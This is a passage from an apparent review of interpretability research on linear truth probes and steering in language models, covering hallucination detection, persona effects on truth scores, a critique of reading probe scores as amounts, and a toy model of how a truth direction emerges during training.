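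*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) also reports a positive result, for a different kind of error. It used a linear probe to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that a source text doesn't support, and adding or removing the probe's direction changed how often a model hallucinated. The probe reads the activation at the last full stop of a passage followed by a possible continuation. Its F1 score was up to 0.99 on news summaries. On stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut, it was between 0.70 and 0.84 with the two larger versions of Gemma 2.

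This task may suit steering better because the right information is already in the prompt, so pushing the model to stay close to the source could reduce hallucinations without helping it recall or calculate anything. Steering could also work even if the direction doesn't specifically represent consistency. Another language model wrote the unsupported continuations by inserting an extra detail, so the direction might partly represent added detail. O'Neill and colleagues note that their probing results don't show that the direction is unique.

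### Truth scores under a persona

A probe's score and a model's answer can change together without one causing the other. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models endorsed 41 to 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. Truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

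Removing the truth directions reduced the personas' effect on endorsement by only 0 to 13 per cent. For example, if a persona raised endorsement from 5 to 65 per cent, cutting that increase by 13 per cent would still leave endorsement at about 57 per cent. If the answers depended on what the probes measure, removing the directions should have undone most of the effect.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. The persona appears to change the answer and the truth score through separate routes, so the two would correlate highly even if the score had no influence on the answer. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with light additional training.

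The truth scores respond to the content of the persona. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compared falsehoods that people of a given period believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. Under a persona from that period, truth probes marked down the period's beliefs less than the other falsehoods, so the probes weren't simply scoring all falsehoods higher. This happened with every method of creating a persona and with nearly every persona.

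Ghosh is fairly confident about the behavioural effect but less certain about the mechanism, and the study used only linear probes. One alternative explanation is that the removal was incomplete. As the formality example showed, removing a reading direction can leave much of the variable in place, and later layers could also rebuild it from other tokens. Training new probes after the removal, at the same layer and at later ones, would show how much truth information remained.

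If the removal was complete, the findings weaken the case for using truth probes as lie detectors more than they weaken the case for a coherent axis. Several probes could detect the same internal variable, which the model computes but mostly doesn't use when answering as someone else.

### Whether a score is an amount

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, uses two steering experiments on language models to challenge the common practice of reading a score as an amount. Under that reading, an activation with twice the projection contains twice as much truth or confidence.

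In the first experiment, a single vector v steered a model towards four different tasks, one of which was to respond with negative sentiment. The task depended on the vector's size. Adding α₁v produced only the first task, α₂v only the second, and so on. If the vector's size were the intensity of one feature, a larger multiple should have produced more of the same behaviour.

In the second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Adding two feature vectors therefore doesn't always combine the features.

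Three neurons in a feed-forward layer are enough to make a network respond to only one range of sizes. Let p be the projection onto v, and let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider the sum

r(p − 1) − 2r(p − 2) + r(p − 3)

The group's output is 0 when p is below 1, rises to 1 at p = 2, falls to 0 at p = 3 and stays there. Other groups of neurons could respond to other ranges of p and trigger other behaviours. Each neuron takes a weighted sum as its input, but the network's response to the vector is far from linear.

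Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which searches for whatever works and may find vectors unlike anything the model normally produces. Hewitt replies to this objection that other steering vectors are no more natural, since an average of activations is also an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and that optimised vectors steer better and harm the quality of the text less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these vectors.

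This is a good reply to the claim that every direction represents one feature, whose intensity is the size of the activation along that direction. It is less effective as an argument about probe scores, because natural scores can be defined as those that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose right and wrong answers average 0.6 and −0.6 on a correctness score, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all natural scores then lie between −4 and 4. Steering the score to 20 shows how the network handles an activation it would never normally compute, but gives little evidence about the difference between scores of 1 and 2.

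Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. To test whether a correctness direction does, researchers can check whether the share of right answers rises steadily with the natural score, then steer in small steps within that range and see whether the output changes steadily too. Without these checks, there is no reason to say that an answer scoring 2 has twice as much of anything as one scoring 1. The higher score is evidence that the answer is more likely to be right only if the ranking holds on similar data.

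### Training a model until a truth direction appears

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why a model trained only to predict text would develop a truth direction. To investigate, they built a transformer small enough for them to follow every step.

#### Why truth helps to predict text

Their explanation is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next one better.

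The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent of the events were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected by chance. This is weak support, because such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would count as containing a false event.

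The artificial training data follow the pattern exactly. Each sequence has four parts, x y x′ y′, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ; otherwise, both are random. The same words appear in true and false sequences, so the wording can't be used to identify which case applies.

The benefit of tracking truth is easy to calculate. A model that doesn't use the first pair has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the alternatives. A model that knows whether the sequence is true avoids that uncertainty. When there are many possible attributes, its average loss on the last attribute is lower by

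H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is a full bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, the value in most of the experiments.

#### How the model computes it

The simplest version has one attention layer that averages information from the tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which divides the resulting vector by its length. Ravfogel and colleagues found that training gives the attention layer a regular structure. Every word has an input vector, which represents it when the model reads it, and an output vector, which the model uses to predict it. With all strengths set to 1, the layer works as follows:

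1. From "France" it subtracts the input vector for France and adds the output vector for Paris, the attribute it has memorised.
2. From "Paris" it adds the input vector for France, the matching subject, and subtracts the output vector for Paris.
3. It combines the two results. For France and Paris, everything cancels and the result is zero.
4. For France and Rome, the result is −in(France) + in(Italy) + out(Paris) − out(Rome). These four vectors are at right angles and have length one, so the result has length 2.

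At this point truth affects the vector's length, but no linear probe can reliably detect whether a pair is true. Any linear score is the sum of one contribution from the subject and one from the attribute, so the scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The two true pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold if both false pairs score below it.

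Normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference along one direction. Suppose the vector also contains a component of size 1 that is the same for every pair. For a true pair the total length is 1, so dividing by it leaves this component at 1. For a false pair the total length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the component shrinks to 0.45. A probe that reads this component can separate true from false pairs.

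The change in scale that encodes truth in this model also affects its confidence in its predictions. After a true pair, the model divides by a smaller length, which leaves larger scores for the next attribute, so it predicts the memorised one with more confidence. After a false pair, its predictions are more spread out.

#### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches and at that stage predicted them with near certainty even after a false pair. The linear encoding appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples), and at about the same time the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs. As in the simpler model, probes applied before normalisation did no better than chance.

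The encoding appeared later when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false. It did not appear when every sequence was true, except in a simplified version with fixed attention. Training the attention in that version led the model to attend only to the current token, which removed the comparison.

The researchers saw the same sequence in small transformers with feed-forward layers, trained on natural-language statements such as which language a person speaks. However, they trained on only one type of fact at a time. The most important question for a general correctness axis is whether facts about languages and birthplaces would come to share a direction, and they left that to future work.

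#### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that a coherent truth axis can arise in a model that wasn't trained to classify statements. The model combines its 512 memorised associations into one quantity, which it uses for prediction. A probe that reads this quantity detects something the model has computed, unlike a probe that adds up weak cues itself.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions of this mechanism on Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages people speak, though they don't claim that large models use it. Putting two false statements rather than two true ones before a new statement made the correct final word about 4.6 times less likely. Adding three times the difference of means at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false statements.

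The first result supports the idea that the model tracks how reliable the preceding text is, although the model might simply be imitating a pattern of wrong answers. The steering result is harder to interpret because the change to the activations is so large. Adding three times the gap between the false and true averages to an activation at the false average moves it past the true average by twice that gap, which may be outside the range that ordinary text produces.

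The artificial data also defines truth as whichever attribute appears most often with a subject. The model compares its input with what it has memorised, so it would mark a common misconception as true. A memorised false birth year would pass the same comparison, so right answers and confidently recalled wrong ones could score the same even on a real internal axis.
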